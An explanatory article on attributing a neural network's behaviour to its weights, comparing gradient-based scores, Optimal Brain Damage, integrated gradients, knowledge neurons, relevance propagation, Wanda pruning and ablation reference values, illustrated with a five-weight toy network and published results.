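# Locating the weights that implement a behaviour in a neural network: attribution scores, rankings and tests against known answers

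## What it means to locate a behaviour in the weights

Functional attribution scores each part of a trained neural network by how much it contributes to a chosen behaviour. The behaviour may be narrow, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", or broad, such as following instructions. A part may be a single weight or a whole layer. Researchers use the scores to decide which parts of a network to change, remove or inspect.

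"Locating a behaviour in the weights" describes an aim and has no standard definition. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, called their method functional contribution analysis. They damaged several elements of a network at a time and looked for the contribution values that best predicted how the damaged network would perform. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use the term "component attribution". Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, attribute function to "neural units", while *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (2026) uses the term "functional sensitivity". The word "attribution" is also ambiguous. In language processing, it generally means finding a source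 that supports what a model wrote, according to *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023).

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to studying a network. In one, researchers take the network apart and ask what role each piece has. In the other, which includes functional attribution, they start with a role and look for the pieces that fill it.

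### Weights, neurons, heads, layers and checkpoints

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that changes with the input. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. Many networks then replace negative results with zero, using the function max(0, x). In a worked example from *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), the products for one neuron add up to 3.596 and the bias is −5. The total is −1.404, so the activation is 0.

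Training adjusts a network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. After training, they stay the same for every input. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), today's networks have millions to trillions of parameters.

Most language models are transformers, which stack many layers with the same structure. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. Both blocks add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which is the input to everything later. "Neuron" has two meanings here. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it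 for one entry in a list of activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pair of weight vectors in the feed-forward block, one that determines which inputs activate the neuron and one that determines what it adds to the residual stream. Locating weights requires the second definition, because the first refers only to activations.

A component is whichever of these units receives a score, and the choice greatly affects the size of the search. The five language models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each have two to four billion weights, 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. None of these units is a natural division of the network. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers appear to be too coarse.

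A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further for some purpose. Subtracting the checkpoint saved before fine-tuning from the one saved after gives the weight difference, one number per weight. Any change in behaviour that came from the fine-tuning must be due to this difference.

### An example network

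A network with five weights is enough to show most of the difficulties:

y = a·b·x + c·x + max(u·x, v·x)

The weights are a = 2, b = 3, c = 1, u = 4 and v = 3.9. For the input x = 1 the three terms are 6, 1 and 4, so y = 11.

The two weights in the term a·b·x work only together, since the term is zero if either weight is zero. In the term max(u·x, v·x), v is a backup for u. At x = 1 the term equals u, which is 4, and v has no effect. Removing u only lowers the term to 3.9, the value of v.

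Both arrangements have counterparts in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare them to AND gates and OR gates. An attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate. The OR gates include "backup heads", which start performing a task only when researchers disable the head that normally does it. Real backups tend to compensate only partly (about 70 per cent in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), whereas v replaces u almost completely.

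### Four choices behind every score

An attribution score is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In its simplest form it compares the network as trained with a network in which one component has some other value:

score of component i = average over inputs x of [ F(x, network as trained) − F(x, network with component i at its reference value) ]

Here F is the target function, the number that represents the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues subtract in this order, but Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A component that raises F therefore has a positive score under one convention and a negative one under the other.

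Computing the formula requires choosing a component, a target function, a reference value and the inputs. Shah and colleagues make these choices explicit in their definition, which starts from a set of components at a chosen level of detail, an output function, a method of ablation (replacing a component with its reference value) and an example.

Shah and colleagues scored 22,720 components in one image classifier, where each component was a filter, and 82,944 in another, where each was a row of a weight matrix. In the example network, a researcher could score a and b separately or treat the pair as one component. The pair's contribution is straightforward to state, but the contribution of a alone depends on b.

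For classifiers, Shah and colleagues used a margin as the target function, the output score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. Open-ended text is harder to reduce to a number. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged next-word scores too narrow for studying how a model follows instructions. They instead measured how closely an internal activation vector lined up with a direction they had extracted by comparing prompts with and without an instruction. Their scores therefore relate directly to that internal state and only indirectly to the text the model writes.

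Common reference values are zero, the component's average over many inputs, its value on another input, and its value in another checkpoint. The choice affects what the experiment measures, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the replacement activations come from its Italian translation, the experiment finds where the model represents the language. If they come from "The Louvre is in", it finds where the model handles the landmark. Zero is not a neutral choice either. Shah and colleagues stress that a component set to zero remains in the calculation and pushes later activations away from their normal values.

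If the reference is another checkpoint, the question becomes which weight differences account for a change in behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reference. A weight that fine-tuning did not change then scores zero under the simple formula, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Which weights implement a behaviour depends on the inputs. At x = 1 the example network uses u, and v is the backup. At x = −1 it uses v, because −3.9 is larger than −4. The choice of contrasting prompts also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts that distinguish the two people but misses parts that matter equally for both prompts, such as whatever makes the answer a country.

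Some scores do not replace any parameter values. Functional sensitivity, for example, measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in one parameter, averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs. This in effect uses a reference value very close to the trained value, and the other choices still have to be made.

Methods also differ in how they use the scores of several components together. Shah and colleagues fit their scores so that the sum for the components left in place, plus a constant, predicts the output after an ablation. Arora and colleagues need only the order in which to restore components to best preserve the behaviour, so adding the same constant to every score would not change the ranking.

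### Neighbouring questions

Locating weights is a form of component attribution, which scores the parts of a network. It shares much of its mathematics with feature attribution, which scores the words of the prompt, and data attribution, which scores the training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the target of data attribution as how much the behaviour would change if one training example were given more or less weight. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the three kinds. All of them rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, and methods have moved from one field to another. However, their results are not interchangeable. If a model answers "Rome", "Colosseum" may be the decisive word in the prompt and a travel guide the decisive training document, but neither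 finding identifies any of the weights involved.

A part of the network that carries a signal can also be mistaken for one whose own weights produce it. Sun and colleagues warn that a module can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if the capability does not reside mainly in that module's parameters. The final addition in the example network is an extreme case. It has no weights, but it carries all three terms, so overwriting its result with 11 restores the output no matter what has happened to the five weights.

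Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit with a similar structure, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back the answer, because that output already includes the effect of the head. The experiment is sound, but someone who used it to locate the weights would miss the head. The same caution applies to causal tracing, a technique for finding where language models keep facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes causal tracing as an estimate of how much information about a fact a hidden representation contains. This estimate doesn't identify which weights put the information there. Weight patching tests the weights more directly, by moving them from one checkpoint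 into another while the input stays fixed.

### Sufficient, necessary and specific

Claims about location usually concern a set of components. A set is *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour when all other components are at their reference values. It is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. It is *specific* if a comparable random set does not have the same effect and the effect does not extend to unrelated behaviours.

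*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests whether a proposed circuit (a set of parts and the connections between them) is sufficient by setting every other component to zero. A test of necessity instead sets the proposed part to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A part can pass one test and fail the other. In the example network, a is necessary for the product term but cannot produce it without b. And u is not necessary for an output close to 11, although at x = 1 the network uses u and not v. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) includes similar redundant pairs in a purpose-built network of 24 components, where removing one member of a pair has little effect but removing both disables the module. For such reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats as strong evidence for a circuit a pattern of results that includes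 both restoring the behaviour and destroying it.

Sufficiency also depends on how close a match the researcher requires. If 3.9 is close enough to 4, then adding either u or v to a, b and c gives a sufficient set in the example network, so there is no single right set. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for simulated nervous systems. In its walking simulator, a circuit of 148 neurons is sufficient at the published tolerance, and the search found no one or two of them that could be deleted without losing sufficiency. In another simulation, the input and output neurons alone reproduce most of the response, so an almost empty circuit passes. A claim of sufficiency therefore means little without knowing how well the network does when nearly everything is removed.

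Coarse components are often not specific to one behaviour. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks. For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. They call this excess "necessity", which is one half of specificity under the definitions above. But removing another task's circuit did about as much harm. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than that with one scoring method, and by 5.4 more with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which many tasks need. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, although the neurons varied a great deal between examples.

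### Uses of a location

Which of these properties matters most depends on why someone wants to locate the behaviour. Someone editing a model to correct an outdated fact, for example, wants a specific set of weights, so that the edit doesn't damage the model's other knowledge. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for direct weight editing, accordingly rates an edit on how much it improves the model, how much it damages other abilities and how precise the change is.

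Necessity matters more when the goal is to remove memorised data, such as a private address that a model can recite. If u held the address and v held a near copy, deleting only u would achieve very little. Shah and colleagues worked on a related problem, making an image classifier "forget" an entire class by ablating components they chose using their scores.

Pruning shrinks a network and reduces the compute it needs by discarding parts, so the remaining parts must be sufficient for the task. A common shortcut is to discard small weights, on the assumption that they contribute little. Dixit and colleagues tested this assumption on networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with about 50 hidden neurons, they found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its contribution without regularisation (a training penalty on large weights), but a high correlation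 with it. In regularised networks of 200 hidden neurons, they could remove the 160 lowest-scoring neurons without losing accuracy, while removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance.

Auditors ask what fine-tuning changed in a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, which can reveal a change in behaviour that is hard to see in its answers. Finding the weights behind that change then requires using the weights from before fine-tuning as reference values.

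## Scores from gradients

Scoring every weight by ablation takes a separate run for each one, so a large model needs billions of runs. Gradients give an estimate of each score without these separate runs. The gradient of the target function F with respect to a weight is the rate at which F changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all of them in one forward and one backward pass per input.

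### From a Taylor expansion to a score

A Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another. If one weight moves from its trained value w to a reference value r while the others stay fixed, then

F(w) − F(r) = (w − r)·g − ½·(w − r)²·h + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient and h is the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient changes, both computed at the trained weights. The left side is the result of an ablation, and gradient scores differ in which parts of the right side they keep.

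The raw gradient is g alone. Gradient times weight, g·w, sets the reference value to zero and keeps only the first term. When F is the log-probability of an output, researchers often average the squared gradient to get the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output probabilities shift, in whatever direction, as the weight changes.

For the example network at x = 1, with y as the target function, the scores are:

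| Score | a | b | c | u | v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.9 | – |
| Raw gradient | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times weight | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Actual drop in y when the weight is set to zero | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 13.1 |

Gradient times weight predicts the effect of ablation exactly for a, b and c, because y is linear in each of them. It fails for u, because the slope at u = 4 contains no information about the backup v. The estimate is 4, which is how much y would fall if u and v were both set to zero, but ablating u alone lowers y by only 0.1. The scores add up to 17, although y is 11, because the 6 from the product a·b·x is counted twice.

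The raw gradient is a poor measure of which weights implement a behaviour. In a product, the gradient of each factor is the product divided by that factor (6/2 = 3 for a and 6/3 = 2 for b), so the smaller factor always gets the larger gradient. The raw gradient works well for finding which weight to nudge for the largest effect.

To average gradients over inputs, we must also choose whether to square them first. The gradient for a is 3 at x = 1 and −3 at x = −1, so the plain average is zero, although a matters for both inputs. Squaring before averaging prevents this cancellation. It also gives u and v equal scores, since each is active on one of the two inputs.

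### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 gives a = 20 and b = 0.3, and leaves y the same for every input. But the raw gradients change from 3 and 2 to 0.3 and 20, which reverses their order. Gradient times weight is still 6 for both. In any network with max(0, x) neurons, multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. A score that changes under this rescaling is therefore not determined by the function the network computes.

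*Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, from August 2026, addresses the problem directly. Its functional sensitivity is the root mean square of the gradient:

S_i = √( average over inputs of ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖² / number of outputs )

where f is the network's output and θ_i is parameter i. S_i changes under rescaling just as the raw gradient does, and the paper leaves it that way. The correction applies to a second set of numbers, the attribution coefficients c_i. These describe a small joint change to all the parameters that would move the network's function in a chosen direction, for instance by rotating a classifier's boundary. Usually many different changes would do, and the standard convention picks the one with the smallest sum of c_i². That sum depends on the scale of the weights. The paper instead minimises the sum of S_i²·c_i²,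 in which the two effects of rescaling cancel.

If only a and b are changed to raise y slightly in the example network, a supplies 69 per cent of the increase before the rescaling and 0.02 per cent after it under the standard convention. Under the corrected convention, a and b each supply half in both cases. A ranking by S_i alone can still change under rescaling.

The paper's experiments also show that this information is local. One experiment took a classifier trained to separate a disc from the ring around it and moved its parameters step by step in the direction that should rotate the learned function. The function rotated as predicted when the direction was recomputed at every step, but a trained network could drift far from the prediction when the initial direction was kept.

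### Second derivatives and Optimal Brain Damage

If the target function is the training loss, the average gradient in a well-trained network is close to zero for every weight, useful or not. This is because training stops near a minimum. The first term of the expansion is then negligible, so the score has to come from the second derivative.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built a pruning method on this observation. They wanted to know how much the error E would rise if they deleted a set of weights, and the full second-order answer needs a second derivative for every pair of weights. Their network for reading handwritten digits had about 2,600 parameters and therefore 6.5 million such entries. They made three simplifying assumptions: that the network is at a minimum, that terms beyond the second order are negligible, and that the effects of deleting several weights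 simply add up. What remains is one number per weight, the saliency:

saliency of weight w = ½·h·w²

Computing it for all weights costs about as much as computing the gradient.

In the example network, let the error be E = ½(y − 11)², so that the trained weights are at the minimum. The second derivatives equal the squared gradients, 9, 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the saliencies are 18, 18, 0.5, 8 and 0. Deleting a raises E by 18, as predicted, but deleting u raises it by only 0.005, so its saliency of 8 is far too high, for the same reason as before. Adding saliencies can also give the wrong total. Deleting a and c together lowers y by 7 and raises E by 24.5, but their saliencies sum to only 18.5 because the method ignores the pairwise term, which is 6 here. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a rival method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticised this omission.

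On the digit network, deleting the least salient weights first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same plot. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 per cent of the parameters, and then underestimated it. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete 60 per cent with almost no loss of performance. The 30 per cent figure is the relevant one for locating a behaviour, because retraining lets the surviving weights compensate for the deleted ones.

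Whether a layer appears to contribute to a behaviour can depend on the target function chosen to represent the behaviour. One example is an older version of the network, with 10,000 parameters, from which an entire layer was removed after its saliencies were charted. The squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits.

### Integrated gradients

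A gradient taken at a single point gives an input a score of zero if the function is flat there, even when the input has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so the gradient-based score for x is zero.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference point to the actual one. They designed it for input features such as pixels. Written for weights, the formula is

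score of weight i = (w_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂w_i evaluated at r + α(w − r) dα

where w and r are now the full lists of trained and reference values, so that all the weights move together as α goes from 0 to 1. The main attraction is a property called completeness: the scores add up to F(w) − F(r). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line.

In the example network with a reference of zero, the gradient for a at the point α is 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying this by a = 2 gives a score of 3, and the same calculation gives 3 for b. The weights c, u and v have constant gradients along the line and score 1, 4 and 0. The total is 11, as it should be, and rescaling a and b does not change the scores.

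In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up. With 20 steps, the simple sum they use gives a and b 3.15 each, and the scores total 11.3.

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. If the path from zero raised a to 2 before raising b to 3, the product would stay at zero while a rose, and b would receive all 6. The straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable variables alike, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the choice is still a convention. Backups raise a similar ambiguity. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), where integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ while a method from economics splits it equally. They call a preference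 for either result "somewhat subjective". In the example network, v gets no credit because u is ahead of it along the whole path.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as still the most widely used path method for input features. The method is applied to weights less often, mainly in image processing. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (2021) used a path through parameter space and found that as few as 1 per cent of a network's filters distinguished one kind of image damage from another. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, use the same idea to adapt one network to a series of repair tasks. They train a baseline network that only reproduces its input and a target network that repairs one kind of damage. They then average the gradient of the loss at 50 points on the line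 between the two sets of weights and multiply by the weight difference. They add up the resulting scores and pick the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring filters within those layers.

A trained baseline is a sensible reference value because it removes the credit for merely copying the picture. The adapted networks performed well with about a tenth of the extra parameters that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, requires. This result supports the ranking only indirectly, because Feng and colleagues generate new filters at the chosen positions, and new filters might work reasonably well at other positions too.

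### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of integrated gradients inside a language model concerns facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", the target function was the probability of "Dublin", and the components were the neurons of the feed-forward blocks, 3,072 in each of 12 layers. The score of a neuron with activation n was

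score = n × ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂n evaluated at αn dα

with 20 steps in place of the integral. As written, the formula moves one neuron at a time. Completeness then makes the score equal to the probability with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron at zero, which is simply an ablation. The reported running time of 13.3 seconds per fact is much too short for 20 separate runs per neuron, so in practice they probably moved many neurons together. In that case the equality holds only for the sum.

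For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum. From these, they kept only the neurons shared by most wordings of the same fact, to filter out those that respond to grammar or particular words. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number does not measure how many neurons a fact needs, because they had adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five.

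Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen for high activation alone lowered it by only 1.5 per cent. The selected neurons were also fairly exclusive, with two facts of different types sharing 0.09 of them on average, against 1.92 for neurons chosen by activation. Subtracting the old answer's vector from the output weights of about four neurons per fact, and adding a multiple of a new answer's vector, made the new answer the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases. Editing random neurons never did. These results show that the neurons influence the answers, but they were far from strictly necessary, since a drop of 29 per cent leaves most of the probability in place.

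Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the attribution on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a model that predicts the next word, and got a very different result. Over 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons came from one group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whereas neurons that stored individual facts should differ between "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general, mostly pushing towards common function words, and that integrated gradients fail to distinguish influence from storage.

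The test covered a single layer of a small model and few prompts, and Balogh leaves open whether the BERT result has the same explanation. The low overlap Dai and colleagues found suggests it may not, but their filter would not have caught the problem, because a neuron that scores highly for every fact also scores highly for every wording of one fact. Later work has applied the method to a broader range of targets. *Truth Neurons* (2025), for example, uses integrated gradients to look for neurons associated with truthfulness in feed-forward and attention modules.

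### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides a quantity instead of computing a slope. It starts with the output score, called relevance, and splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it:

relevance passed from neuron j to neuron i = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here z_ij is the activation of i times the weight connecting it to j, z_j is the total input to j, and R_j is the relevance of j. If a neuron with relevance 8 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. Each layer therefore has the same total relevance as the one above it, apart from any share assigned to biases. The division becomes unstable when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator.

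*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states that the method's basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input if the network's only nonlinear function is max(0, x). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same result for linear layers and notes that the gradient version needs no division, and so no stabilising constant. If each weight's score is the share that flows along its connection, the same argument gives gradient times weight. In the example network the scores would again be 6, 6, 1, 4 and 0. The total is conserved from layer to layer, but a and b are in different layers, so adding up all the weights' scores still counts the product twice.

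Relevance propagation becomes a distinct method when it uses other rules, for instance for attention. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can then give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is a clear defect when scoring pixels, but less clearly one when scoring weights, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways and the scores ought to reflect that. It is reasonable to require only that the scores stay the same when weights are rescaled without changing the function.

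Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) apply the method to individual weights of Llama and OPT language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*. They average each component's relevance over a set of sample texts, sort the components and set the least relevant to zero. Samples of general text give a ranking for compression, and samples from a single task give a circuit for that task. To remove toxic output, they compare the scores from toxic text with those from general text, then prune the weights that matter mainly for toxic text. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons in multilingual models by their relevance to particular languages, and *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with relevance coefficients in a fast approximation to activation patching.

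### Weight magnitude and Wanda

Two popular pruning scores use no target function. One is weight magnitude, the absolute value |w|. In the example network, it ranks the unused backup v second, and it depends completely on the arbitrary scale of a and b.

Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), multiplies the magnitude by the size of the input that the weight receives:

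score of the weight from input j to output i = |w_ij| · ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over a small set of sample texts. The method removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output neuron and does no retraining. The reason for including the inputs, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, is that a few activations in large language models are consistently much larger than the rest, so even a small weight attached to one of them can matter. According to the same report, Wanda does much better than magnitude and about as well as SparseGPT, a more expensive method that uses second derivatives.

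The product |w_ij|·‖x_j‖ is exactly the size of the change in output i when the weight is removed. Wanda therefore measures a weight's effect on the next neuron and ignores whether anything later in the network depends on that effect. Rescaling multiplies all the weights into a neuron by the same factor, so it doesn't change Wanda's ranking, which compares weights only within one output neuron. But the scores don't rank weights across the whole network or show whether a weight promotes or suppresses a behaviour.

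### Large weights that do nothing, or do harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied how badly the size of a weight can mislead. They used a transformer small enough to measure thoroughly, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers scored virtual weights, which come from multiplying weight matrices together, rather than the stored parameters. For example, the model has a list of 256 numbers for each token on the way in and another list of 256 on the way out. Multiplying the matrix of input lists by the matrix of output lists gives one number for every pair of tokens, which measures how strongly seeing one directly promotes the other as the next token. The researchers calculated virtual weights for all the direct paths through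 the model, after replacing the feed-forward block with a close approximation whose 4,096 units are easier to interpret. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each stored parameter. Nobody can delete a single virtual weight from the actual model, because changing one stored parameter alters thousands of them.

Each virtual weight gets two measurements. *Effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the output probabilities:

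effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's contribution to the score of every possible next token, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions, with each token counted in proportion to its predicted probability p. This is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The estimate uses the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, and Turner and colleagues describe it as a direct descendant of Optimal Brain Damage. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they ablate the weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without it.

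For a weight w that feeds a single output token, effectiveness reduces to ½·w² times the average of s²·p(1 − p), where s is the strength of the input and p is the probability of that token. A large weight can therefore have very low effectiveness, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1. For example, a weight that adds 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001 has less than 1/200 of the effectiveness of a weight that adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.3.

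The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it, and the small effect it does have is harmful. It can exist because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, so their vectors overlap in unintended ways, and training leaves an overlap in place if it does little harm. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

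A weight's size is sometimes a useful guide. For a unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most helpful. But for one that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script and were useless or harmful. Across the whole model, weights with low effectiveness had almost no influence on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mixture of helpful and harmful. The sampled weights with the highest effectiveness were all helpful, and in every group of weights the most effective helpful one had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful one.

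Removing the least effective 45 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss on new text by 0.0001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing 70 per cent raised it by 0.0107 and removing 85 per cent by 0.0702. Training had lowered the loss from 8.32 nats, the value for random guessing, to 3.38, so removing 85 per cent of the virtual weights reversed about 1.4 per cent of that improvement. Pruning by size raised the loss far more at every level.

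Even after the 85 per cent cut, some 50 million virtual weights remain, about 17 times the number of stored parameters. Keeping only 1 per cent of all the virtual weights, roughly as many as there are stored parameters, made performance much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average. According to the paper, a better score is unlikely to produce a much shorter list, and describing the model in different units is more promising. Neither measurement scales easily to the largest models. Both concern prediction on all kinds of text, so finding the weights behind one behaviour would require averaging over text that shows it.

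## Scores from removing or transplanting parts

Ablation, activation patching and weight patching change a component and run the network again to measure the effect, which a gradient only predicts.

### Removing one part at a time

For each input, ablation takes one run of the intact network and one run per component. Scoring all 552,960 MLP neurons in Llama-2-13B on 50 prompts would therefore take more than 27 million runs.

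In the example network, zeroing one weight at a time lowers y by 6, 6, 1, 0.1 and 0. These exact scores put u and v below c, although the backup pair is worth 4 and c only 1.

Restoring weights instead of removing them reveals the backup but hides the product. Suppose all five weights start at zero and the researcher restores one at a time. Restoring u raises y to 4 and restoring v raises it to 3.9, so both score well above c. But a and b each score zero, because neither has any effect without the other. In general, only removing single parts misses backups, while only restoring them misses parts that work jointly. Testing every pair would solve the problem here, but Llama-2-13B has about 150 billion pairs of neurons.

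### Choosing the reference value

A weight is the same for every input, so replacing it with its average over inputs or its value on another prompt would change nothing. Its reference value is normally zero or its value in another checkpoint. Activations allow more choices. Ablating an activation also tests weights indirectly, because setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as zeroing its outgoing weights. Setting it to another constant has the same effect as zeroing those weights and adding a fixed amount to a bias.

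Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation lowers performance. In deletion, the rest of the network loses information it needs about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. It may make the input look like a different input, or create a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They argue that only deletion reflects the component's importance, so the replacement value should cause as little spoofing as possible.

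Their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

Here L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than a*, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

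In the example network, the loss depends heavily on the replacement value. Suppose the component is the activation b·x, the inputs are x = 1 and x = 3, and the loss is the squared change in y. The activation is then 3 or 9. Setting it to zero gives an average loss of 180, replacing it with its value on a randomly drawn input gives 72, and replacing it with its mean, 6, gives 36. The mean is also the optimal constant here, because y depends linearly on the activation. In a network with nonlinear steps after the component, the mean and the optimal constant usually differ.

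Li and Janson compared six reference values on prompts in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and Mary hands over an apple, for instance, GPT-2 Small completes the sentence with "John". This task, indirect object identification, is a common test case for patching methods. They scored every attention head and MLP block:

| Reference value | What replaces the activation | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | Optimal score as a share of this score (median) |
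|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | Its value on a random prompt from the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | Its average over prompts from the task | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual mean | Its average over prompts with other names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | Its value on the same prompt with other names | 1 | 88.9% |

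A typical component looks about nine times as important when the reference value is zero as when it is the optimal constant. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.59, so two researchers who studied the same model and task with different reference values could publish quite different rankings.

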